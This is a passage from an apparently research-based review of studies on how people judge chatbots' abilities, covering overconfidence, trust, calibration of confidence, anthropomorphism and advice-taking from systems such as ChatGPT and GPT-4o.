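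Overestimation was common at every level. The 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, while the 22 highest scorers all got 16 and guessed 17.7 on average. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves on this kind of test, and strong performers slightly underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that a second study with 452 people replicated the findings. Most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, and often copied the question in and accepted the result.

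This may reflect people's opinion of ChatGPT as much as their opinion of themselves. Before they began, participants expected ChatGPT to get about 16.5 questions right on its own, and they later believed they had scored about the same. Someone who passes each question to a chatbot and accepts its answer is estimating the chatbot's score when they estimate their own.

Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately. More than half of all participants scored 14, 15 or 16, so actual scores differed little across much of the sample. When people score about the same and all overestimate their scores, the more confident ones will be further off. The finding therefore mostly reflects confidence, and doesn't show that people who know more about AI are worse at telling which answers are wrong.

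The link between AI literacy and guessed scores may not reflect knowledge of AI, because participants rated their own literacy on 31 items instead of taking a test. Someone who generally thinks well of their own abilities will tend to give high numbers for both their literacy and their score. Participants also rated their literacy after answering the logic questions, so believing that they had just done well with ChatGPT may have led them to rate their AI skills more highly.

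### Students' trust in ChatGPT

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. The 46 who said they understood how large language models work gave ChatGPT an average trust rating of 3.06 out of 5. The 69 who said they did not, or were unsure, gave it 3.35. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Self-reported understanding may not have been the same as technical training. The computer science students, about two thirds of the sample, trusted ChatGPT slightly more than the others did, but the difference was not significant. In an interview, one postgraduate in biomedical AI attributed his caution partly to his technical knowledge. But he also said he had looked up references from ChatGPT and found that they did not exist, which could happen to a student of any subject.

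Trust was more closely tied to use than to understanding. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43, compared with 2.85 among the rest. Using it may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more. Bouyzourn and Birch also found that perceived expertise was one of the strongest predictors of trust, while perceived humanlikeness did not predict it significantly.

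### Different kinds of AI literacy

The studies measured different kinds of literacy and different outcomes, which may explain why the three sets of results seem to conflict. People who know less about AI want it more and trust it more, yet people who know more are the most overconfident when they use it.

| Study | How the researchers measured knowledge of AI | What went with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
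| Tully and colleagues | Multiple-choice tests | Less willingness to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but higher ratings of its capability |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 31 ratings of one's own literacy | More confidence in one's score with ChatGPT, and less accurate guesses about it |
| Bouyzourn and Birch | Students' own reports of whether they understand language models | Lower trust in ChatGPT |

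Some of these findings may be compatible. If people who know more about AI also think it is more capable, they have reason to expect a high score when they use it. They may still prefer a human to write an opinion piece, and they may trust ChatGPT less in general because they know it can invent things. No study in the table measured all of this in the same people, so this is only a possible explanation.

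Self-ratings also seem to be a poor substitute for a test of AI knowledge. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of a chatbot during a science task nor how well they did on it. A workshop on AI changed their behavior more clearly than it changed their ratings. Testing the separate question of whether real knowledge protects people from a chatbot's wrong answers requires a task in which some of the answers are wrong.

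### Machine, tool or companion

People also form opinions of chatbots from what they hear about them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three videos about large language models made for the study, each just under five minutes long. One presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and explained their uses, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and section on how the models learn from data.

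In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as doing computations or feeling tired. The ratings fell into three groups: cognitive, emotional and bodily. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. It also raised ratings of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. The researchers' emotional group is broader than attributed experience because it includes holding beliefs and having intentions. Ratings of bodily capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale whatever people had watched.

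The effect persisted when Chen and colleagues left out the capacities that the companion video had mentioned, which suggests that participants drew further conclusions of their own and did not just repeat what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings compared with no video, perhaps because many people already thought of language models as machines or tools. Watching any video made people more certain of their ratings, although the average rating across the three videos did not differ significantly from the average without one.

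The companion video also made language models seem more humanlike, but the average rating only rose from 2.15 to 2.62 out of 7, still well below the middle of the scale. In the ten-country study, most people found a chatbot humanlike after talking to it for a few minutes. A conversation may do more than a description to make a chatbot seem human, although the two studies used different scales and samples.

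The companion video led people to attribute the most mind to language models, but it also produced the lowest average trust in what the models write (4.31 out of 7, against 4.77 for the tool video). Average trust in the two groups that watched neither video was in between.

### Whether the videos changed reliance

In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before each answer, they read a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were right, and half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. According to one response, for example, people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but diving there is completely banned.

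The videos made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was 76.6% after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% without a video. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it did not detectably change their overall reliance.

Contradictions made people less likely to agree with Theta. They agreed with 85% of its consistent responses and 62% of its inconsistent ones. The gap was wider among those who had watched the machine video, at 87% and 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a chatbot as a machine may help people stay alert. They had planned this comparison in advance, which makes a chance result less likely, but only one of the three videos had this effect.

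Noticing more contradictions would not have raised people's scores on average, because half of the inconsistent responses were right. Participants had little else to judge the responses by, since the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory. They agreed with wrong responses more often than with right ones (80% against 71%), although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Outside the experiment, a contradiction may be a better sign that something is wrong.

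Views of language models also changed between the two experiments. The average rating on the cognitive capacities included in both surveys fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in nine months, even though the models had improved. People may have become more familiar with the models' faults, but the researchers also screened participants differently, by how much they said they knew about AI in the first study and by how often they used language models in the second.

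The second experiment offers a more direct sign that experience matters. Some participants rated the models' capacities before seeing Theta's eight responses, several of which were plainly contradictory, and others rated them afterwards. Among people who had watched the tool video, the cognitive rating was 5.33 before and 4.79 after. Among those who had watched the companion video, it was 5.83 before and 5.41 after, so seeing the responses undid much of what that video had added.

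## How people infer ability from the answers they see

In the last experiment, contradictory answers made people think less of language models, so experience can change opinions. But most wrong answers don't contradict themselves. A user who can't tell that an answer is wrong has to judge the chatbot by other things, such as how long its answers are, how quickly they arrive and how sure they sound.

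### What the model's probabilities show and what people believe

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that language models' answers were correct. Each person read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

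The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which users don't normally see. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the letter the model picked. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

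They used two measures of how well confidence matched accuracy. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. If people give a set of answers a 90% chance of being right and 60% are right, the error for that set is 0.30. The other measure, a form of discrimination based on confidence instead of acceptance, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

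| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People reading ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People reading wording that matched the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
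| People reading wording that matched the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. It was wide for the multiple-choice questions, where people mostly overestimated the models, and narrow for trivia. For all three models, people were only slightly better than guessing at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

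The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gap. The researchers wanted a similar number of questions at each level of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger set of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% would have been right about trivia in general and still looked overconfident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model's probabilities separated the two much better on the same questions.

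People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging the answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

All three models are now old. People who trust every answer from a more accurate model would have a smaller calibration error, but they would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

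### Wording and length

In the second part of the study, 179 participants read explanations that Steyvers and colleagues had altered to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the probability the model gave its answer. Participants were more confident in the answers when the wording expressed more certainty.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments where the two happened to match, so no participant used a chatbot that worked this way throughout. Both measures improved, as the table shows, so such wording is a possible remedy. The researchers chose the cut-offs between the three levels of confidence to give good results, which makes the improvement look larger. For GPT-3.5, however, the results averaged across all the cut-offs they tried were still better than with ordinary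 explanations. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because those who doubted the model's answer rarely knew a better one.

The altered explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version was a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence).

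Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people used length as a shortcut. But longer explanations also contain more reasons, and participants may have been responding to those. Either way, the extra text raised their confidence without helping them find the mistakes.

The researchers suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, that a model's explanation may sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after its answer, so the most probable continuation may be text that supports that answer.

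### Speed, ease and the word "algorithm"

People also judge confidence by how quickly an answer comes. This works reasonably well with other people, who tend to answer faster when they are more confident. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested whether people judge machines the same way.

In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They rated how confident each seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated the person's and the robot's choices in the same way, with the same accuracy and speed. Faster choices seemed more confident, especially when the robot made them. Correct choices also seemed more confident when the pattern was easier.

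Participants rated the robot as more confident than the person (54 versus 46 on average), even though the two behaved alike. The difference remained when the researchers replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" and showed no picture of it. It shrank to about 4 points when the task was to compare the populations of two countries, and there was no significant difference overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

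These results suggest that people expect machines to be good at some tasks and not others. The last experiment tested the effect of such expectations directly. Participants first watched two algorithms make choices and saw whether each choice was right. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both 65% accurate and stopped showing whether the choices were right. People still rated the algorithm that had started out better as more confident (59 compared with 55). Because the researchers controlled what people saw at the start, this experiment shows that a belief about accuracy can change how confident later choices seem.

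In the first experiment, the robot's advantage was largest at the start and shrank as people watched it make more choices. Experience therefore reduced the effect of expectations, but participants could see the patterns and judge each choice for themselves, which someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually can't do.

The participants watched robots and algorithms make simple choices and did not talk to a chatbot. An older paper, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), gives evidence that speed affects trust as well as apparent confidence. A chatbot's speed is a particularly poor clue to its ability, because a slow reply may be due to a busy server or to a model working through the problem before answering, which often makes the answer better.

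### From one answer to the next

Users can't test a chatbot on everything, so they generalize from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such generalizations. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate.

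For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a right answer about a television comedy, for example, is unlikely to affect what someone expects on arithmetic. The researchers trained a program on the survey data to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so seeing a mistake probably affects people's opinion more than seeing a success does.

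People seem to generalize about models much as they do about each other. Someone who can do university physics can almost certainly do school arithmetic, but a language model's abilities may not follow this order. In one example, people who saw Llama 2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it then got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user may notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. The same user may see the second model solve an advanced problem and trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks the same number of questions in each subject, a third of the second model's answers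 will be wrong. However, the user also gets correct answers in advanced calculus, which the first model can't provide.

The evidence that this happened with real models is weaker than the argument. For a cautious user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 scored lowest of eight models on how well people's expectations matched its performance. But all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers calculated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using the program's predictions of what people would believe. For a user who needs to be only 50% sure, GPT-4 scored highest. These models are several generations old, and we can infer little about current models from their particular mistakes.

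In a later experiment, people used AI advice instead of reading about one answer. For *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. About half, chosen at random, received AI-written plans to help with the second and third events. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each plan.

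People who received the plans became more confident in the AI's information about those events, by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the others. Nothing in the plans showed which steps were missing, and people who received them included 18% of the missing steps in their own plans, compared with 25% among people who had no AI help. But their higher confidence was not simply a mistake, because their own plans were more complete overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% without help.

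The extra confidence did not clearly carry over to the fourth event, which everyone planned alone. Before starting it, people who had used the AI plans were not significantly more confident in the AI than those who had not, but the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.068), so a small effect is possible. Together with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, this suggests that a good experience on one task often changes expectations about that task more than about the chatbot in general.

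### What makes a chatbot seem human and what makes people trust it

People also infer ability from a chatbot's manner. The researchers in the ten-country study could not test whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems more competent, because their chatbots all seemed about equally competent. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied competence directly.

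The study's 115 participants, whose average age was 21, had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each person talked about one randomly assigned topic: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view) and affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings) in the same way.

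Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every two exchanges. The table shows how much the average rating rose between the lowest and highest levels of each quality.

| What the researchers varied | Rise in humanlikeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No significant change | 2.31 |
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No significant change |

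Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no clear effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Warmth mostly made it seem more human. Nearly all of these gains came between the low and medium levels. Making an already competent chatbot more competent raised trust by only about a third of a point.

Warmth may have raised trust partly by making the chatbot seem more competent. The warmest chatbot scored 0.40 points higher on perceived competence than the least warm one, and high cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by 0.80. Affective empathy did not raise perceived competence significantly, and it did not raise trust either. These results fit that explanation, but the researchers did not test whether perceived competence accounted for the changes in trust.

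It is unclear what the competent chatbot did differently, because the instructions associated competence with confidence as well as skill, and the researchers did not report checking whether the answers were correct. The least competent version may have given worse answers, which would be a good reason to trust it less. Or it may have given similar answers more vaguely or hesitantly, in which case people were responding to style. The researchers also asked people how much they trusted the chatbot but did not test whether they relied on it.

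People who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot about 0.7 points more humanlike than those who discussed biology or history, but they did not trust it significantly more. Two people may therefore disagree about how humanlike a chatbot is because they discuss different topics with it. Each topic had only about 30 participants, so the size of the difference in humanlikeness ratings is uncertain.

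### Why experience does not bring people together

If users always found out whether an answer was right, people with very different first impressions would come to agree. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time. One user starts out believing it is right 90% of the time, and another believes 60%. Each holds this belief as firmly as if they had already checked ten answers. Both then check 50 more answers and find that 40 are right. Their estimates are now about 82% and 77%, so the gap between them has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 5.

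If both users find out whether each answer is right, their estimates move to 82% and 77%. The first user, for example, now has 9 + 40 right answers out of 60. If they find out about only five answers, of which four are right, their estimates are 87% and 67%. If they also judge the other 45 by what they already believe, the first user counts 90% of them as right and the second counts 60%. This moves their estimates to 89% and 62%, almost as far apart as at the start, although both users have seen the same 50 answers.

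It is unknown how often people find out whether a chatbot's answers were right in everyday use. It probably depends on what they use it for. A programmer whose code crashes learns of the mistake at once, while someone who asks about medieval history may never learn of it. Experiments show that people can miss mistakes and feel surer at the same time. In one described by The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, AI advice reduced accuracy from 27% to 9% while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%.

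Good experimental evidence shows that people rely on style, at least wording and length, when they can't check an answer. The evidence that earlier beliefs affect how people interpret new answers comes from studies of algorithms making simple visual choices, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. No experiment described here followed chatbot users for months to see whether their estimates of its ability grew closer together. If users mostly judge answers by style and by what they already believe, that could help explain why participants in Colombatto and colleagues' advice experiment rated ChatGPT's intelligence about the same whether its advice was more or less accurate.

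## Who takes a chatbot's advice: seeming intelligent against seeming conscious

The same experiment also tested which beliefs about a chatbot go with taking its advice. Someone might follow ChatGPT's advice because it seems intelligent, or because it seems to have an inner life and so to understand people. To compare these explanations, Colombatto and colleagues had the same 410 Americans rate ChatGPT's mind and make decisions with its help.

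### Forty questions about countries

Each participant answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After answering, they saw a choice presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from ten people who had answered the questions in an earlier study, and each participant saw the choices of one of them. The researchers measured advice-taking as the share of conflicting advice that a person followed. The advice conflicted with a participant's first answer on about 39% of questions, and people switched on 58% of those.

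Participants occasionally had to answer questions about which country ChatGPT had just chosen. The researchers excluded 82 of the original 500 for getting too many of these questions wrong, so the results leave out people who barely looked at the advice.

About half the participants did the country questions first, and the rest began with the ratings. 43% gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for conscious experience, and the average ratings were 59 for attributed intelligence and 12 for attributed experience. The consciousness rating had an average of 21.5 and a median of 6. A minority of high ratings pulled up the average, which makes belief in a conscious ChatGPT look more common than it was.

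People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent also tended to rate it as more capable of experience. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.42 between the two ratings.

### How strong is the link with intelligence?

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched to its answers more often. In a regression that held attributed experience constant, each extra point of attributed intelligence on the 100-point scale went with 0.31 percentage points more switching. This figure applies to someone who attributes almost no experience to ChatGPT, because the regression allowed the effect of each rating to depend on the other.

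Intelligence ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. Someone whose rating was one standard deviation higher than another person's would switch about 8 percentage points more often, or roughly once more in the whole experiment.

This relationship is modest, although Colombatto and colleagues call it strong. Some people almost always switched and others almost never did, with a standard deviation of around 36 percentage points, so 8 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The published statistics imply a partial correlation (the correlation that remains after accounting for the other rating) of about 0.19, or 4% of the variance. There is strong evidence that the relationship exists. The Bayes factor was 635, meaning that the data multiplied the odds that intelligence ratings help to predict switching by 635. For someone with an average experience rating, the increase may be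 nearer 11 points than 8, but the evidence that the two ratings interact in this way is weak.

### Experience and consciousness

Attributed experience had the opposite relationship with switching. Its coefficient of −1.04 isn't directly comparable with 0.31, because it describes someone who gives ChatGPT no credit for intelligence, which few people did. For someone who gave ChatGPT an average intelligence rating, the published figures suggest a coefficient nearer −0.45, although rounding makes this estimate very rough.

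The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. Differences in how people use rating scales could produce the same result. Suppose two people both rate ChatGPT's intelligence at 60, but one rates its experience at 5 and the other at 40. The second person may tend to give higher numbers on every scale. If so, their 60 for intelligence reflects a lower opinion than the first person's 60, and we would expect them to switch less. The published analysis does not separate these explanations.

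Consciousness ratings had a slight negative correlation with switching (r = −0.10). The Bayesian analysis did not show whether the true correlation was slightly negative or zero, but it gave strong evidence against a positive one, because the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. The ordinary significance test (p = 0.043) deserves less weight, because the researchers had planned for 200 participants and recruited more when the first results were inconclusive. Checking the data repeatedly makes it more likely that a significant result will arise by chance.

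People who think ChatGPT might be conscious were no more likely to take its advice on a factual question. Consciousness ratings rose with attributed experience and, less strongly, with attributed intelligence, and these two have opposite relationships with advice-taking that may have cancelled out. This may also explain why Chen and colleagues' companion video raised both kinds of rating without detectably changing reliance.

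Someone who used companion apps such as Replika and Character AI more than once a day would be expected to rate ChatGPT's consciousness about 31 points higher than someone who never used them, and to switch about 16 percentage points less often. How often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT did not predict their consciousness ratings or how often they switched. These comparisons were exploratory, and at least half of the participants had never used a companion app.

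### Changing what people believe about the machine

The ChatGPT experiment did not manipulate participants' beliefs about the chatbot, so a third factor, such as knowing little about population sizes, may explain the link between how intelligent they thought it was and whether they switched answers.

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues provide causal evidence from a different task in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024). In their last experiment, 150 people played two games for money with a robot. In one, they decided how much to give it. The other was like the trust game described earlier, in which the partner could return some of the money. The researchers varied two statements about the robot, one on whether it could plan actions and exercise self-control and the other on whether it could feel pain.

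People sent more money in the trust game when they read that the robot could plan and control itself. Reading that it could feel pain did not increase the amount they sent, but it did make people more generous in the first game. This supports the idea that people treat a machine's ability to think and its ability to feel as reasons for different kinds of behavior. It also fits the earlier suggestion that humanlike design does not raise trust unless it makes a chatbot seem more competent.

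The robot experiment is only indirect evidence about advice, however. A robot that can't plan can't decide to return the money, so the description was directly relevant to the game. The ability to plan is much less relevant to whether a machine knows the population of Colombia.

### What people say and what they do

Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust from trusting behavior in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. The two diverged in the ChatGPT experiment, where people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25) but switched to its answers slightly less often.

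People who reported more trust in the chatbot tended to take more of its conflicting advice. The share they took correlated at 0.41 with general trust and at 0.58 with trust on the countries task. But people's answers about general trust also reflect things unrelated to switching on these questions, and consciousness ratings seem to be related to those other things.

Some of the difference may come from asking about trust in general rather than trust on a specific task. Trust in ChatGPT's advice on the countries task had a correlation of only 0.11 with consciousness ratings, and the Bayesian analysis did not clearly support even that. Someone who finds ChatGPT good company may think of that when asked about trust in general, yet still doubt its knowledge of geography. A tendency to choose high numbers on rating scales would also raise both consciousness and trust ratings without affecting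 how often someone presses the key to switch.

A survey could therefore find that people who see chatbots as conscious trust them more without showing that those people accept more wrong answers. The researchers cite earlier work in which making an artificial agent more humanlike similarly affected people's reported trust more than their behavior.

### More switching, but not better switching

Some of the advice was right, so taking it was not always overreliance. In this experiment, the supposed ChatGPT was right 62.5% of the time, and participants were right 62.7% before they saw its answers. After they had the chance to switch, their accuracy was 63.1%, not a significant improvement.

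These figures suggest that people were barely able to tell when they should switch. Each question had two possible answers, so when the participant and the adviser disagreed, exactly one was right. Since both were about equally accurate overall, the advice must have been right in about half of the disagreements. To end up at 63.1%, people must have switched about 60% of the time when the advice was right and about 57% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a *d′* of about 0.07, where 0 means no ability to tell right advice from wrong. On average, each person switched to about 4.6 right answers and 4.4 wrong ones.

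People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT probably accepted more wrong answers, but also more right ones, by about the same amount. The published results do not show whether they were better or worse than others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A better adviser would change the effect on accuracy. Suppose the advice had been right 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent of the participant's. The adviser would then be right and the participant wrong on about 35% of questions, with the reverse on about 3%. Someone who switched in 58% of disagreements would finish with about 81.5% right, while someone who switched in 66% would finish with 84%. The person who thought more highly of the chatbot would do better, even if they couldn't spot its mistakes. If the advice were right only half the time, switching more often would lower the score.

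Participants also had good reason to take the advice. They believed it came from ChatGPT, and a real language model would probably have estimated the populations of large countries more accurately than the ten earlier participants did.

People also did not adjust to the quality of the advice they received. Those who happened to get more accurate advice did not take significantly more of it (r = 0.06) or rate ChatGPT as significantly more intelligent. Wrong answers did not make people more cautious, as they switched answers in 57% of disagreements in the first 20 questions and 60% in the last 20.

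This is weak evidence that people fail to learn from a chatbot's mistakes. The program told participants whether they had remembered ChatGPT's choice correctly, but not whether that choice was right. Someone who didn't know which country was larger couldn't tell when the advice was wrong. The advice also agreed with participants' own answers on most questions, which may have made ChatGPT look reliable even when both were mistaken.

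### Competence, integrity and benevolence

Attributed intelligence does not include honesty, so a user may think a chatbot is clever but suspect that it makes things up. *When the bot walks the talk* (Lalot and Bertram, 2024) tested a broader model of trust that psychologists developed for relationships between people. In this model, how much people trust someone depends on their general readiness to trust and on how they judge that person's ability, integrity (roughly, honesty and sticking to principles) and benevolence (meaning well). Trust then affects what they are willing to do.

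*Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025), the University of Basel's account of research on trust in chatbots, reports that perceived ability, which is close to perceived competence, and perceived integrity were important for trust. Benevolence mattered less as long as the chatbot had the other two. In the main study, which followed two pilots, 1,001 people saw example conversations with an invented chatbot called Conversea and then imagined talking to it themselves.

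The result for ability is consistent with the link between attributed intelligence and switching, and with the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, in which people trusted a more competent chatbot much more. Lalot and Bertram also found that people who anthropomorphized Conversea more tended to trust it more. This need not conflict with the negative link between attributed experience and advice-taking, because Lalot and Bertram measured trust by asking people about it. When the ChatGPT researchers asked about trust, it also correlated positively with consciousness ratings.

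Some participants saw a personalized version of Conversea that, for example, addressed the user by name and referred to earlier conversations. They found it more able, benevolent and humanlike than the impersonal version and were more willing to use it, but they did not trust it significantly more. Anthropomorphism, not trust, explained why they wanted to use it. Somewhat surprisingly, trust did not rise with perceived ability, perhaps because the personalized version did not seem to have significantly more integrity.

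The study measured participants' intentions to use the chatbot and their willingness to share personal information with it. Participants did not have to accept or reject any answers, so we can't tell from their replies whether perceived integrity protects people from a chatbot's mistakes or makes them more likely to accept them.

### Would personal advice reverse the pattern?

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that believing a chatbot can feel could matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health. Comforting someone after a breakup may seem to require feelings in a way that knowing the population of Germany doesn't. If so, people who think a chatbot can feel might be more willing to follow its advice on these personal subjects.

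The closest test is a Korean experiment, *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* (Lee and Hahn, 2024). A scripted chatbot called Allen asked 137 people about a stressful event in their relationships with others. It also gave some of them practical advice and expressed understanding and encouragement to others, while the rest got only the questions. Participants then rated the effectiveness of its messages on a seven-point scale.

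The researchers measured belief in Allen's mind in two ways. They asked people directly whether it could think, act and feel pain or fear. They also showed people a cartoon in which Allen said it liked a gift it did not want, and asked why it said so. They counted people as implicitly attributing a mind to Allen if they answered that it did not want to hurt the giver's feelings, but not if they answered that its algorithm made it reply that way.

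| What Allen did | Effectiveness rating from people who did not implicitly attribute a mind | Effectiveness rating from people who did |
|---|---|---|
| Asked questions only | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Added practical advice | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Added emotional support | 3.2 | 4.5 |

Emotional support seemed much less effective to people who did not implicitly see a mind in Allen than to people who did. This gap was significantly larger than among people who were only asked questions, but the gap for practical advice was not. Lee and Hahn did not directly compare practical advice with emotional support. A rough calculation suggests that the difference between their gaps (0.6 points for practical advice and 1.3 for emotional support) could easily be due to chance in groups of fewer than 50 people.

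By contrast, when asked directly about Allen's mind, people who said it had one rated its messages as more effective, and this link did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. The researchers combined thinking and feeling into one score, so their results don't show whether people accept emotional support from a chatbot because they think it can feel. Participants also judged how helpful the messages were but did not have to follow them.

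Kadambi and colleagues found little sign of a reversal. People did not trust the chatbots significantly more when the topic was personal or when the chatbot seemed to share their feelings. Accounting for the topic also added little to the results. But only about 14 people discussed each topic with each set of chatbots, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between, say, relationship advice and history.

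Feelings may count for more in decisions about money, another personal matter. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky. In the first, 301 people in relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between two investment funds. Either their romantic partner or an AI adviser then recommended the other fund. People were more willing to follow their partner's advice than the AI's, and feeling that the adviser cared about them predicted this willingness much better than believing the adviser was competent.

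That comparison is biased toward finding that feelings matter, since a partner and software differ far more in how much they seem to care than in most other ways. A second experiment, with 298 people, is more informative because it also compared two AI advisers. Participants were more willing to follow one called "Alex" than one without a name, and about as willing to follow Alex as to follow their partner. Feeling cared for again seemed to be the main reason. But seeming to care is closer to warmth than to attributed experience, since people can think a chatbot means well without thinking it feels anything. The money was also imaginary, and participants only rated how likely they were to take the advice.

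*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that studied the real decisions of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

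This rate is high, but the countries task defined following advice more strictly. It counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, whereas here someone the chatbot told to exercise more may already have been planning to. People here also reported their own behavior, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers expected it.

In the trial, people who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had done so, which helps to interpret studies that measure only intentions. People were also more likely to follow surprising advice, but ratings of how safe or concrete the advice was did not clearly predict whether they followed it. When GPT-4o had access to personal information about users, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not.

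Luettgau and colleagues reported no ratings of how intelligent or conscious GPT-4o seemed, so their trial can't show whether people who thought it had feelings were more likely to follow its advice on relationships than on careers. A similar trial could test this by first asking participants to rate the chatbot's mental capacities.

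## Who checks a chatbot's answers

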